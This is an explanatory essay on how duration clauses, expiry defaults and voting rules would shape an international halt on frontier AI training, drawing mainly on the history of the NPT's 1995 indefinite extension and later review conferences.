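# Fixed terms, extension conferences and expiry defaults for an international halt on frontier AI training

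## What decides whether a treaty ends or continues?

A treaty's duration clause sets how long the treaty binds the states that join it and what must happen for it to continue or end. The clause usually appears near the end of the text, among the procedural articles. It matters mainly when the parties disagree, because if a conference fails to reach a decision, the clause determines whether the treaty continues or expires.

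Whether a treaty ends or continues can depend on its *default*, meaning what happens to it if its parties decide nothing. Suppose 90 states have joined an international halt on frontier AI training, which is an agreed stop or ceiling on training AI systems beyond a stated level. After some years, they meet to decide its future. Fifty want to keep the halt and 40 want to end it, but any decision needs two thirds of the parties, which is 60 votes. Under a *lapse rule*, the halt ends on a set date unless the parties decide to renew it. The 50 are ten votes short, so the halt ends. Under a *persistence rule*, the halt continues until the parties decide to lift it. With the same split, the 40 are 20 votes short, so the halt continues.

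The default also affects the talks before any vote. How much a state can demand depends on its *fallback outcome*, the result it faces if bargaining fails, and the default determines that result for both sides. A state that wants the halt to end only has to wait under a lapse rule, but has to win votes under a persistence rule.

### What a halt would restrict

Training is the stage at which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal values until it performs well. Frontier systems are the most capable of their day. Proposals for a halt usually limit training computation, the amount of calculation used in a training run. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes such a cap and asks how an agreement built on it should end. Finke notes that this question has had little attention so far.

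Models would still improve under such a cap through better training data and algorithms, and systems at least as powerful as today's would probably stay in use. Finke distinguishes a "relaxation condition", on which the parties raise the cap, from a "termination condition", which ends the agreement for good, and notes that raising the cap far enough amounts to ending the agreement. A halt can therefore end gradually, through a series of increases in the cap.

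Finke also assumes, pessimistically, that no party can switch off another's AI hardware. If so, a great power would keep to the agreement mainly because breaking its word would harm its reputation. The end date is therefore very important, because once the halt lapses, a country can start a very large training run without breaking its word.

### Where the idea stands in December 2026

No such halt is in force. Public argument over the idea intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes his plan as action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Wagman would rather have Washington and Beijing agree beforehand on which warning signs trigger a slowdown or pause than negotiate a permanent speed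 limit. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, but the senior Chinese AI figures who responded at a forum in Hong Kong did not. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, who would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. In Washington, one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause, while President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

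The American and Chinese governments are discussing AI, but nothing close to a limit on training. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a further round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next session. Yet in December the Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, still described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. The most concrete result of the leaders' November meeting in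 Shenzhen is an understanding, which Bessent announced on television, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement contains this understanding, and it has no duration clause.

### Four kinds of duration clause

The simplest clause is a **fixed term**, under which the treaty ends on a set date and states that want more time have to conclude a new treaty. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed a renewal of "no more than five years". The parties used that renewal shortly before the ten years were up. This left the treaty with a fixed end date, and it has since expired.

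A **fixed term with an extension decision** also has an end date, but the treaty allows the term to be extended. New START was in this category for its first ten years, as was its predecessor, the 1991 START treaty, which had a 15-year term and allowed a further five years if both sides agreed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years. An *extension conference* is a meeting scheduled by the treaty itself to decide whether, and for how long, the treaty continues. A *review conference* is a periodic meeting that examines how a treaty works but does not decide whether it continues. If delegates at a review conference fail to agree, the treaty remains binding, but the same failure at an extension conference ends the treaty if it has a lapse rule.

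Under **automatic renewal**, the treaty continues for a further period unless a party objects or gives notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, worked in much this way. Its minimum term was around 14 years, after which it continued until a signatory gave notice. Any one signatory could do so without giving a reason, and its notice ended the treaty for everyone within two years. Such an arrangement protects a treaty much less than a persistence rule under which many states must agree to end it.

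The remaining type is **unlimited duration with a withdrawal right**, which lets a party leave on its own, usually after a period of notice. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons all have such clauses. The usual ground for leaving is "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject, but the other conditions vary considerably. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention must give three months' notice and a statement to the UN Security Council. A party to the 2017 treaty must give twelve months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over.

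Finke reviewed these treaties and the main climate and ozone agreements and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was achieved. They either expire after a fixed term or continue indefinitely and let states withdraw. None offers a model for a halt that would end once AI had become safe enough to develop further.

Finke's survey doesn't show how common each type is across treaties in general, because Finke picked agreements for their likeness to an AI agreement. Four of them started with a set or minimum term (START, New START, the Washington treaty and the NPT), and three have unlimited duration by their own text. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies how states design treaties, and Allison Nau published a statistical analysis in 2010 that covered notice periods for leaving 86 international agreements. Finke recommends four months' notice for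 an AI agreement and places that at the 28th percentile of their sample, so roughly seven in ten of those agreements require longer notice. This comparison concerns how fast a single state may leave, not how many treaties have fixed terms.

### Expiry, withdrawal, suspension and amendment

Expiry releases every party at once, while withdrawal releases only the party that leaves. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, the treaty continued to bind all the others, many of which still do not accept that North Korea has left. In a treaty between two states, withdrawal by one ends the treaty for both, as happened when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty with Russia in 2002. An AI halt would probably fall between these cases. Finke imagines the NATO states and China as members, and if either the United States or China withdrew, the agreement would remain legally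 in force but have little left to restrain.

The length of notice matters because of *breakout time*, the time a party would need, once it stopped complying, to reach the capability the halt forbids. Finke's four-month notice period comes from a related calculation, about a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who learn of the project and give notice at once would be free to respond by the time it is ready.

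A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out its obligations, but the treaty remains in existence. Russia suspended New START before the treaty's term was up, alleging American violations, and the end date did not change. An amendment changes what a treaty requires without ending it. In a halt, the obvious amendment would be a higher ceiling on computation. Drafters can also write the steps for raising the ceiling into the original text, so that no amendment is needed. Either way, states may agree to loosen a halt even if they cannot agree to end it.

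Under Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty may end, or a party may withdraw, either as the treaty itself provides or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting the other contracting states. A persistence rule can therefore keep a halt in force only while at least one party objects to ending it. A lapse rule gives no similar protection to states that want the halt to continue, because once the date has passed they have to agree on a new one.

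Under Article 56, if a treaty has no provision on termination, denunciation (a state's formal notice that it is leaving) or withdrawal, no party may leave unless the parties demonstrably meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Together with Article 54, this rule makes a halt with no duration clause about the strictest kind there is, because all parties must consent to end it and in principle none may leave. Finke, who cites the UN Charter as a treaty without termination conditions, scores this design low on preserving sovereignty and expects states to break agreements more readily that leave them too little sovereignty.

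Article 62 leaves one narrow exit, for a fundamental change of circumstances. A state may rely on such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks this test could be met if a state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That is debatable, because the drafters of a halt would surely have foreseen this possibility.

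### The date, the majority and the voters

A halt's default is defined by the date, the majority needed to depart from the default, and who counts as voting, so saying only that the halt "lapses" or "persists" does not fully describe it.

Under a lapse rule, the halt ends on the date the treaty sets. Under a persistence rule, the treaty may set a date from which the parties can vote to lift the halt, or it may set no date. With a short term, the parties must often decide whether to continue the halt, and its supporters must win each time.

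The size of the required majority determines how often the default has any effect. If all of the 90 states vote, and renewing the halt requires the same majority as lifting it, the default decides the outcome whenever neither camp can reach that majority. A *blocking minority* is the smallest group whose refusal prevents a decision.

| Majority needed | Votes | Blocking minority | Supporters of the halt at which the default decides |
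|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 46 | 45 | 45 (a tie) |
| Two thirds | 60 | 31 | 31 to 59 |
| Consensus | 90 | 1 | 1 to 89 |

Choosing between a lapse rule and a persistence rule makes almost no difference if the parties decide by simple majority and all of them attend. But if they decide by consensus, the outcome depends almost entirely on that choice, because a single objector can end the halt under a lapse rule or preserve it under a persistence rule.

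Because some states don't vote, the result can depend on whether the required majority is counted from all parties or only from those voting. Suppose 50 states vote to renew, 20 vote against and 20 stay away. If renewal needs two thirds of all parties, it fails by ten votes, although its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than two to one. If it needs two thirds of those voting, it passes with three votes to spare. When all parties are counted, staying away has the same effect as voting for the default, whatever the absent state's government thinks of the halt.

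Drafters can also limit which states must agree. In case agreement among all signatories proves too unlikely, Finke suggests naming a subset whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. For a halt, the natural subset would be the states that have frontier developers. If those are the United States and China, and both must agree, either one could block the move, however many other states have signed.

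## Why did the NPT get a 25-year term, and how was it made permanent in 1995?

The NPT, which entered into force on 5 March 1970, divides its parties into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being, while every other party promises not to acquire any. In exchange, all parties agree to cooperate on civil nuclear energy and, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The states without weapons gave up far more than the five did, so they had more to fear from a permanent treaty.

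### Who wanted a permanent treaty in the 1960s

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty's text. Their separate drafts of 1965 and the identical drafts they tabled in August 1967 all had unlimited duration. The drafts also let a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", an exit clause that first appeared in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* traces this clause from draft to draft, relying on a three-volume history by Mohamed Shaker, a member of Egypt's delegation at the talks. Graham wrote the paper in 1989 as general counsel of the American arms control agency and later toured more than 50 countries to collect votes for making the treaty permanent, so its legal interpretations are those of an interested party.

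Italy and West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons and relied on their alliance with the United States instead, objected to an unlimited term. Bunn (1994), who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, explains that they opposed an unlimited promise because the alliance itself was not unlimited. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), the two governments worried that NATO might dissolve, and they wanted to keep open the possibility that a European institution might one day own nuclear weapons. Switzerland argued in a note to the negotiators that nuclear science was changing too fast for anyone to sign up permanently, and that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. It wanted a definite term, with a conference at the end to decide on renewal.

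Not every state without weapons felt this way. Canada supported unlimited duration, and so did Egypt.

Italy put forward the most developed alternative to a permanent treaty on 24 October 1967, at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the NPT. Its delegate, Caracciolo, was the only speaker on the subject that day. "It is not the lot of man to pledge eternity," he said, according to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967). He compared a permanent treaty to an iron corset that would burst as the world changed, and said he preferred a more flexible one of steel. He added that signing a permanent treaty might pose constitutional difficulties for some countries.

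His amendment gave the treaty a term of "X years", with the number left blank for discussion. The treaty would then renew automatically for every party that had not given six months' notice of withdrawal. In a later version, each renewal would last as long as the first term. Unlike a notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, a notice under Italy's plan would have released only the state that gave it. That state would not have needed to cite extraordinary events or explain itself to the UN Security Council.

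American officials disliked end dates because parties that knew when the treaty might end could prepare to build weapons as soon as it did. In a declassified record at the National Security Archive, an Italian diplomat named Petrignani questions this worry and argues that the treaty's inspections would address it. Graham adds that requiring a new decision to keep the treaty in force would have reopened all the political disputes of the original negotiation.

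### The compromise in Article X.2

In January 1968, the American and Soviet co-chairmen presented new identical drafts with a second paragraph in the duration article. That paragraph became Article X.2 unchanged. It required a conference to meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision required "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty". The exit clause remained in the article as its first paragraph.

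The opponents of permanence won a set date on which the parties would have to reconsider, and the supporters got a treaty that would last at least a generation, which the American delegate said was long enough to serve as a foundation for other disarmament measures. Italy lost its easy individual exit. The drafters replaced it with what Bunn describes as a form of "group withdrawal," in which a majority could end the treaty for everybody, either by choosing a short extension or, if the treaty went on in successive periods, by declining to start another one.

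The conference could make the treaty permanent, extend it for one further period of any length, or extend it for a series of periods. Bunn points out that if "periods" meant only two consecutive 25-year terms, both fixed in 1995, the result would be the same as one 50-year period and the plural would be redundant. Lawyers presume that drafters do not add useless words, so Bunn checked the negotiating history and found that the plural came from Italy's proposal. On this reading, the third option was a chain of automatic renewals that a later conference could stop.

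However, a chain of periods can either continue or end by default, and states proposed both versions before the 1995 conference. Selezneva's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* draws on the recollections of Jean du Preez, a South African delegate. By his account, Mexico was floating a "red light" approach, in which a conference after 25 years could decide not to continue the treaty. South Africa's "third option", presented in January 1995, required a positive vote before each new period could start. If the parties had deadlocked in 2020, the treaty would have continued under Mexico's approach and ended under South Africa's.

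### Would one more period have ended the treaty for good?

Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 110 mostly developing states, suggested extending the NPT by only two years if the nuclear powers had not agreed on a nuclear test ban by 1995. A second extension conference would meet in 1997. Bunn thought this plan dangerous because Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference. He saw "a strong case" that a second would be illegal, in which case the treaty could end in 1997. Graham also held that the treaty would end when a single further period ran out. Shaker wrote, a little more cautiously, that after such a period there "may not be further extensions".

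The parties could in principle have amended the treaty to keep it from expiring, but amendments are hard to pass. A majority of all parties must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. So a majority that voted for a few more years risked setting a final expiry date that it could not later change on its own.

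The lawyers also disagreed about what would happen if the conference reached no decision. India's prime minister Rajiv Gandhi told the United Nations in 1988 that the NPT "expires in 1995", although India was not a party, and Nigeria, which was one, also spoke of the treaty's expiry that year. Graham replied that the treaty would continue indefinitely until a majority agreed otherwise, because X.2 lists only ways of continuing it, not of ending it at the conference. Egypt had accepted the paragraph in February 1968 on the condition that it could not make termination possible after 25 years. The legal scholar Georges Fischer found the text ambiguous and read the preparatory work as allowing a majority to end the treaty after 25 years. Graham reconciled this with the view that the treaty would continue by default by accepting that a majority could set a future end date, though not end the treaty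 at the conference itself.

The negotiating history favours Graham's argument, but the treaty's wording is less helpful to it, because "extended" and "additional" are odd words for a treaty that would have continued anyway. Article X.2 set the conference's date, the majority required and who could vote, but not what would happen if the conference reached no decision. Each camp could therefore claim that deadlock would favour it, and Graham acknowledged that the expiry reading would strengthen states that wanted to end the treaty. Under the persistence reading, a failed conference would have given the American government the indefinite treaty it wanted, but it did not act as though it could rely on that reading and sought votes instead.

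### Counting to ninety

Article X.2 required a majority of all parties, including any that did not attend the conference. When the treaty had just over 160 parties, Bunn expected it to have 170 by the time of the conference, which would make the threshold 86. Early American and Canadian surveys found about 80 states in favour of permanence. By the spring of 1995, the NPT had 178 parties, and the threshold was 90.

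Barely half the parties attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994, according to Onderco and Nuti's introduction to *Extending the NPT?* (2020), a discussion among former negotiators. If attendance in New York had been as poor, no proposal could have won. Selezneva reports that Washington then counted only 50 to 60 supporters of indefinite extension.

The lobbying that followed was more like an election campaign than ordinary diplomacy. Western governments and Russia sent envoys and formal appeals to capitals around the world. They also decided to show their majority before the vote by recruiting as many co-sponsors as possible for one short resolution. Russia had wanted to vote on the opening day, but the United States preferred a late vote to allow time to persuade undecided states. Canada proposed winning over critics and waverers one at a time, and Russia eventually agreed.

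The nuclear powers also made some concessions. The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) describes several made just before the conference opened. On 6 April, Britain and France gave up their demand that a future test ban exempt safety tests. Five days later, the Security Council passed Resolution 984 on the security of states without nuclear weapons. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, thought the most important shift was the earlier American decision to end testing and negotiate a comprehensive ban. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) calls that decision "crucial".

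On the eve of the conference, the Campaign for the Non-Proliferation Treaty counted 79 firm supporters of permanence (reproduced in Selezneva). The conference opened on 17 April with 175 parties present, and 116 of them spoke in the general debate. Rauf and Johnson, who both attended, counted some 80 speakers in favour of permanence, ten against (seven of them Arab states) and seven for some other extension (*After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, 1995). The rest did not commit themselves. Dhanapala then consulted every delegation that had not declared its position. He concluded that a majority favoured permanence, but that many in that majority also wanted much more done about disarmament.

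### Why supporters did not want to win narrowly

Ninety votes would have been legally enough to make the NPT permanent. But Bunn had warned the year before that a bare majority might be counterproductive, because "the losers might go home mad" and even withdraw. The treaty allowed members to withdraw on three months' notice, and it protects them only to the extent that their rivals also belong. According to Selezneva, American officials feared that a thin majority would lack the political and moral authority to hold back the spread of nuclear weapons.

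Dhanapala agreed. He thought a public split over the treaty's lifetime would cast doubt on the parties' confidence in it, and from the start he aimed for a decision without a vote. But he believed the supporters of permanence would not have waited indefinitely for this and would have gone to a vote if they had to, with or without a moral victory.

Pressure on states was one reason to doubt what a narrow win would be worth. Rauf, who sat on Canada's delegation, and Johnson acknowledge that the Western nuclear powers and Russia applied pressure, some of it heavy. They argue that most states had nevertheless decided for themselves that the treaty served their security, and that the endless appeals mainly irritated governments that had already made up their minds. Malaysia's delegate, however, complained that numbers had been "bandied about to cow" the advocates of disarmament. Onderco and Nuti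 report that the American government went to the governments of Mexico and Venezuela and "effectively muzzled" the people behind rival proposals. Some states may have been persuaded and others pressured, and a count of supporters doesn't show which.

### The dispute over secret ballots

This is why the method of voting mattered. The Non-Aligned group wanted a secret ballot, citing the pressure on its members. The Western group and the Eastern group (Russia and former Soviet allies) wanted states to vote openly by name. Even some governments that were ready to support making the treaty permanent asked for secrecy, to assert their independence.

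The parties did settle the rest of the procedure, mostly along lines that Indonesia and the Non-Aligned group had proposed. The parties would vote on all the draft decisions simultaneously. If none won a majority of the parties, the draft with the fewest votes would drop out and they would vote again. Voting would begin on the last Wednesday of the conference, 10 May, which ruled out the early vote that Russia had wanted.

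The parties never agreed on whether a ballot should be secret. The conference worked under provisional rules for more than three weeks, and the UN secretariat prepared for both secret and open ballots. When the conference adopted its rules on 10 May, it left the question to be decided only if a ballot proved necessary.

Malaysia's delegate said afterwards that a secret vote would have produced a different outcome. This can't be tested, but it would have required many states to change sides. By the end, 111 states had sponsored the resolution for unconditional permanence. Even if no other state supported it, at least 22 sponsors would have had to abandon it to bring it below the 90 votes it needed. Dhanapala still did not consider the result certain, because many of the sponsors were also attracted to a rival draft from Mexico. Mexico's draft would also have made the treaty permanent, so a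 secret ballot could more easily have changed the conditions that accompanied permanence than prevented it.

### Three proposals by the deadline

Delegations had until 6 p.m. on Friday 5 May to submit proposals on the extension, and they submitted three. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1995) lists the sponsors.

| Draft | Sponsors | Length of extension | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
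| Mexico | 1 | Indefinite | Disarmament goals, including a test ban, and stricter reviews |
| Canada | 103 at the deadline, then 111 | Indefinite | Nothing |
| Indonesia | 11 at the deadline, then 14 | Successive 25-year periods | Specific objectives set at each review conference |

Canada's draft was so short that delegates called it "naked". Its sponsors included four of the five nuclear powers (all but China) and many developing countries. Italy, Germany and Switzerland, which had opposed an unlimited treaty in the 1960s, also sponsored it. South Africa supported permanence but did not sponsor the draft.

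Mexico first circulated a text that left the length of the extension open. Its revised text made the extension indefinite and called for a comprehensive test ban, an end to the production of material for nuclear weapons, and other steps.

Indonesia's co-sponsors at the deadline were North Korea, Iran, Jordan, Malaysia, Mali, Myanmar, Nigeria, Papua New Guinea, Thailand and Zimbabwe. Under their draft, the treaty would renew automatically every 25 years unless a majority of the parties voted to end it. Malaysia's delegate argued that this would in effect have made the treaty indefinite while preserving a legal basis for judging whether the nuclear powers had met their obligations under it. Bunn, who supported the treaty, had recommended much the same thing in 1994 in case only a small majority favored permanence.

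Rauf and Johnson suggest that the idea might have attracted wider support if the Non-Aligned leaders had agreed on it months earlier. But Nigeria wanted a single short extension, Venezuela had its own version of a renewable term, and Egypt would not back any option without movement on Israel's nuclear programme. Non-Aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, during the second week of the New York conference, but failed to agree on a common position. South Africa and Benin led the opposition to the 25-year plan.

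### South Africa's proposal and the President's group

South Africa's opinion carried unusual weight because it had built nuclear weapons, given them up, and joined the NPT in 1991. It had not always favoured permanence, and one of its senior officials, Peter Goosen, had earlier spoken of building "a bridge away from indefinite extension". The United States lobbied South Africa hard, and President Clinton and General Colin Powell each spoke to Nelson Mandela. On 19 April, Foreign Minister Alfred Nzo announced that his country would support an indefinite extension.

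In return, Nzo proposed a statement of principles on non-proliferation and disarmament, to serve as a "yardstick" for judging how well the parties kept their promises, and a stronger process for reviewing the treaty. According to Onderco and Nuti, Western governments had known they would have to offer the other side something but had hardly discussed what. They had spent their effort on gathering votes and working out the voting rules.

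Dhanapala thought Nzo's speech offered a way to reach a decision without a vote. Many states without nuclear weapons feared that they would lose their leverage over the nuclear powers if the treaty became permanent, and he thought that a stricter review process might restore some of it. He asked the South Africans to draft two papers, one on principles and one on reviews. Early in the second week, he began negotiating over them in a small group known as the President's Consultations, which came to include 25 states. All five nuclear powers belonged to it, along with the coordinators of the regional groups and prominent critics such as Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Mexico and Egypt. Most of the other 150 delegations took no direct part in the drafting and depended on the coordinators to keep them informed.

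Dhanapala sketched a text on extension by hand on 1 May and gave it in confidence to two colleagues, but he showed the group no wording on extension until the other two papers were nearly finished. On 5 May, he met Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, who wanted explicit links between the documents, and each paper then referred to the others. The Indonesians also proposed a list of concrete disarmament objectives, which the group added to the statement of principles.

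The nuclear powers accepted the links but resisted anything that looked like a condition. Graham had argued years earlier that the conference had no power to attach new conditions to the treaty's survival, because doing so would amount to amending it. In the final text, the extension decision "emphasises" the other two decisions but does not depend on them, and Rauf and Johnson call the three "interlinked but not conditional".

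### "A majority exists"

On Monday 8 May, Dhanapala told the conference that none of the three proposals had consensus, and he obtained a 48-hour postponement. In a draft decision he had written the day before, the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some delegations objected to "by consensus" because they accepted that most parties wanted a permanent treaty but did not want anyone to claim that they wanted one themselves. Dhanapala removed the phrase. The final text provides that, "as a majority exists" among the parties for indefinite extension, the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely".

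This wording let the conference record majority support for permanence as a fact, without holding a vote. X.2 required a decision by a majority of the parties, and Canada's list of sponsors showed that one existed. The supporters got a legally binding decision without exposing a division, and the opponents only had to refrain from disputing that the majority existed, rather than vote for something they disliked. The conference also didn't have to settle the argument over secret ballots. Rauf and Johnson note that large conferences commonly adopt decisions without a vote, which can save face once a majority is inevitable.

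The plan to adopt the extension without a vote nearly failed at the last moment. On 9 May, 14 Arab states tabled a resolution that criticised Israel, which has never joined the NPT, for its nuclear facilities outside international inspection. The United States refused to accept a text that named Israel. Egypt had told Washington the year before that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step towards joining, and it now threatened to call a vote, which nearly everyone wanted to avoid by that stage. In Onderco and Nuti's assessment, Egypt could not have stopped the extension, but its ability to disrupt adoption without a vote was enough to win a separate resolution.

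Dhanapala asked for another 24 hours. The negotiators replaced the criticism of Israel with a general call on all states in the region. When the Arab sponsors declined to back the softened text, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored it instead. Iran then objected to a phrase about the Middle East peace process, which delayed the final meeting by almost two hours.

The meeting opened at ten past twelve on Thursday 11 May. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Dhanapala said that a majority clearly existed and that he therefore saw no need for a vote. He asked whether anyone objected. Nobody did, and the conference adopted all three decisions together. It adopted the Middle East resolution a few minutes later, and Dhanapala recalls that his gavel came down "with remarkable speed".

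Delegates raised their objections in speeches after the decision. Malaysia's delegate stated "categorically" that permanence did not have the consensus of the conference. Syria's said that his country could not agree to an extension until Israel joined. Jordan, which had sponsored the Indonesian draft, still thought that draft better but deferred to the majority. China's delegate called the decision unanimous. The decision's wording accommodated all of these positions, and *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the outcome as a consensus that a majority existed.

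### What the package contained

The first decision strengthened the reviews. The parties would still hold a review conference every five years, and from 1997 a preparatory committee would normally meet for ten working days in each of the three years before it. These meetings had been largely procedural, but would now also discuss and make recommendations on how to carry out the treaty. Review conferences were to "look forward as well as back", identifying where the parties should make further progress and how.

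The second decision set out the principles and objectives in twenty paragraphs, on subjects including universal membership, inspections and civil nuclear energy. The most contested part was a programme of action on disarmament. It called for a comprehensive test ban treaty "no later than 1996" and for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of talks on a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. It also called on the nuclear powers to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with the ultimate goal of eliminating them. Only the test ban had a deadline. Malaysia's delegate complained that he and others had pressed for specific, dated commitments on the rest, and that the nuclear powers, "seemingly confident of numbers", had refused.

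The third decision, the extension, clearly changed the parties' legal position, unlike the other two, because it removed the only occasion on which a majority could have let the treaty end. Dhanapala regarded the other decisions as "politically binding", meaning that governments had to honour them even though they were not law. Rauf and Johnson went further, arguing that all three bound every party because the conference had adopted them under X.2. This is hard to reconcile with the text of X.2, which gives the conference authority only over how long the treaty lasts.

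In the Middle East resolution, the conference called on all states in the region that had not joined the NPT, "without exception", to do so as soon as possible and to accept full inspections. It also asked every party, and the nuclear powers in particular, to help establish a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons there. Although the resolution was formally separate from the three decisions, Dhanapala did not believe that the conference would have made the treaty permanent without a vote if the Arab states had gained nothing.

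The conference's last task was to agree on a declaration about how well the parties had carried out the treaty over the previous five years, and it failed. The senior diplomats had spent their time in the President's Consultations, and the committee on disarmament had been deadlocked from the beginning. Rauf and Johnson also noticed that once the extension was settled, Britain and France in particular seemed satisfied with what they had won and reluctant to compromise on disarmament language, while Non-Aligned leaders, angry at the pressure of the previous weeks, refused to accept weaker wording. Late in the evening of 12 May, a day after the treaty became permanent, Dhanapala gave up and closed the conference.

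## Did the non-nuclear states lose leverage when the NPT became permanent?

Until 11 May 1995, a majority of the NPT's parties had the power to set an end date for the treaty, and nearly all of the parties had no nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear states gave up this power in exchange for promises that were politically but not legally binding. Critics say the nuclear powers then had little reason to keep the promises, because nobody could threaten to end the treaty any more. Du Preez (2026), one of South Africa's delegates, agrees in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that permanence "eroded the leverage built into Article X", but he doubts that a renewable term would have served the treaty better.

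### What became of the promises

The test ban was the only disarmament promise with a deadline, and negotiators met it when the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the negotiations, recalls in the discussion edited by Onderco and Nuti that India spent months trying to stop the treaty. Supporters eventually moved the text from the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, to the United Nations in New York. But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later several still haven't. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

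The 1995 conference called for a ban on producing fissile material for weapons to be negotiated quickly, but there is still no ban. The talks are supposed to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any single member can block them, and Pakistan has done so for years.

The promise of "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals set no numbers or dates, so it is hard to say when a nuclear power broke it. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals heavily after 1995. The nine nuclear-armed states had far fewer warheads in January 2025 than in 1995, with 12,241 according to a count in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) describes a rapid expansion of China's arsenal.

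The Middle East has no zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Israel remains outside the NPT. In 2010, the parties agreed that the region's states should meet in 2012 to discuss creating such a zone, but that meeting never took place.

Some less prominent parts of the package fared no better. The principles adopted by the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) made full international inspections a "necessary precondition" for new nuclear supplies to states outside the five. Kimball and Rydell note that many supplier states ignored this after the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India. The principles also suggested that guarantees against nuclear attack could become a binding international instrument. The five have never agreed on one that covers all the NPT's non-nuclear members.

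Negotiators finished the test ban treaty's text by the promised date, but this is only weak evidence that deadlines work. The American government had already decided to seek a test ban before the conference, and that decision may have mattered more than the date. The deadline also covered only the negotiations and did nothing to make states ratify the treaty.

### Six review conferences

The stricter reviews were supposed to make up for the lost end date. Canadian ambassador Christopher Westdal described the aim as "permanence with accountability". Graham recalls agreeing to let the preparatory meetings discuss disarmament after an Indonesian delegate asked him to "give us a crumb". By the late 1990s, according to the Acronym Institute, the nuclear powers "seemed to regret having agreed to so much in 1995" and were resisting any further mechanism others might use to press them. The 1998 preparatory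 meeting ended in deadlock over disarmament, procedure and the Middle East resolution.

The rules allow a vote as a last resort, but in practice the parties adopt final documents by consensus.

| Conference | Agreed outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13 practical steps on disarmament | Private talks between the nuclear powers and seven other states |
| 2005 | None | Disputes over the agenda and the status of earlier promises |
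| 2010 | An action plan, with 22 actions on disarmament | A compromise that included the 2012 meeting on the Middle East |
| 2015 | None | American objection to a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | None | Russian objection to references to the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | None | American and Iranian dispute over a sentence about Iran |

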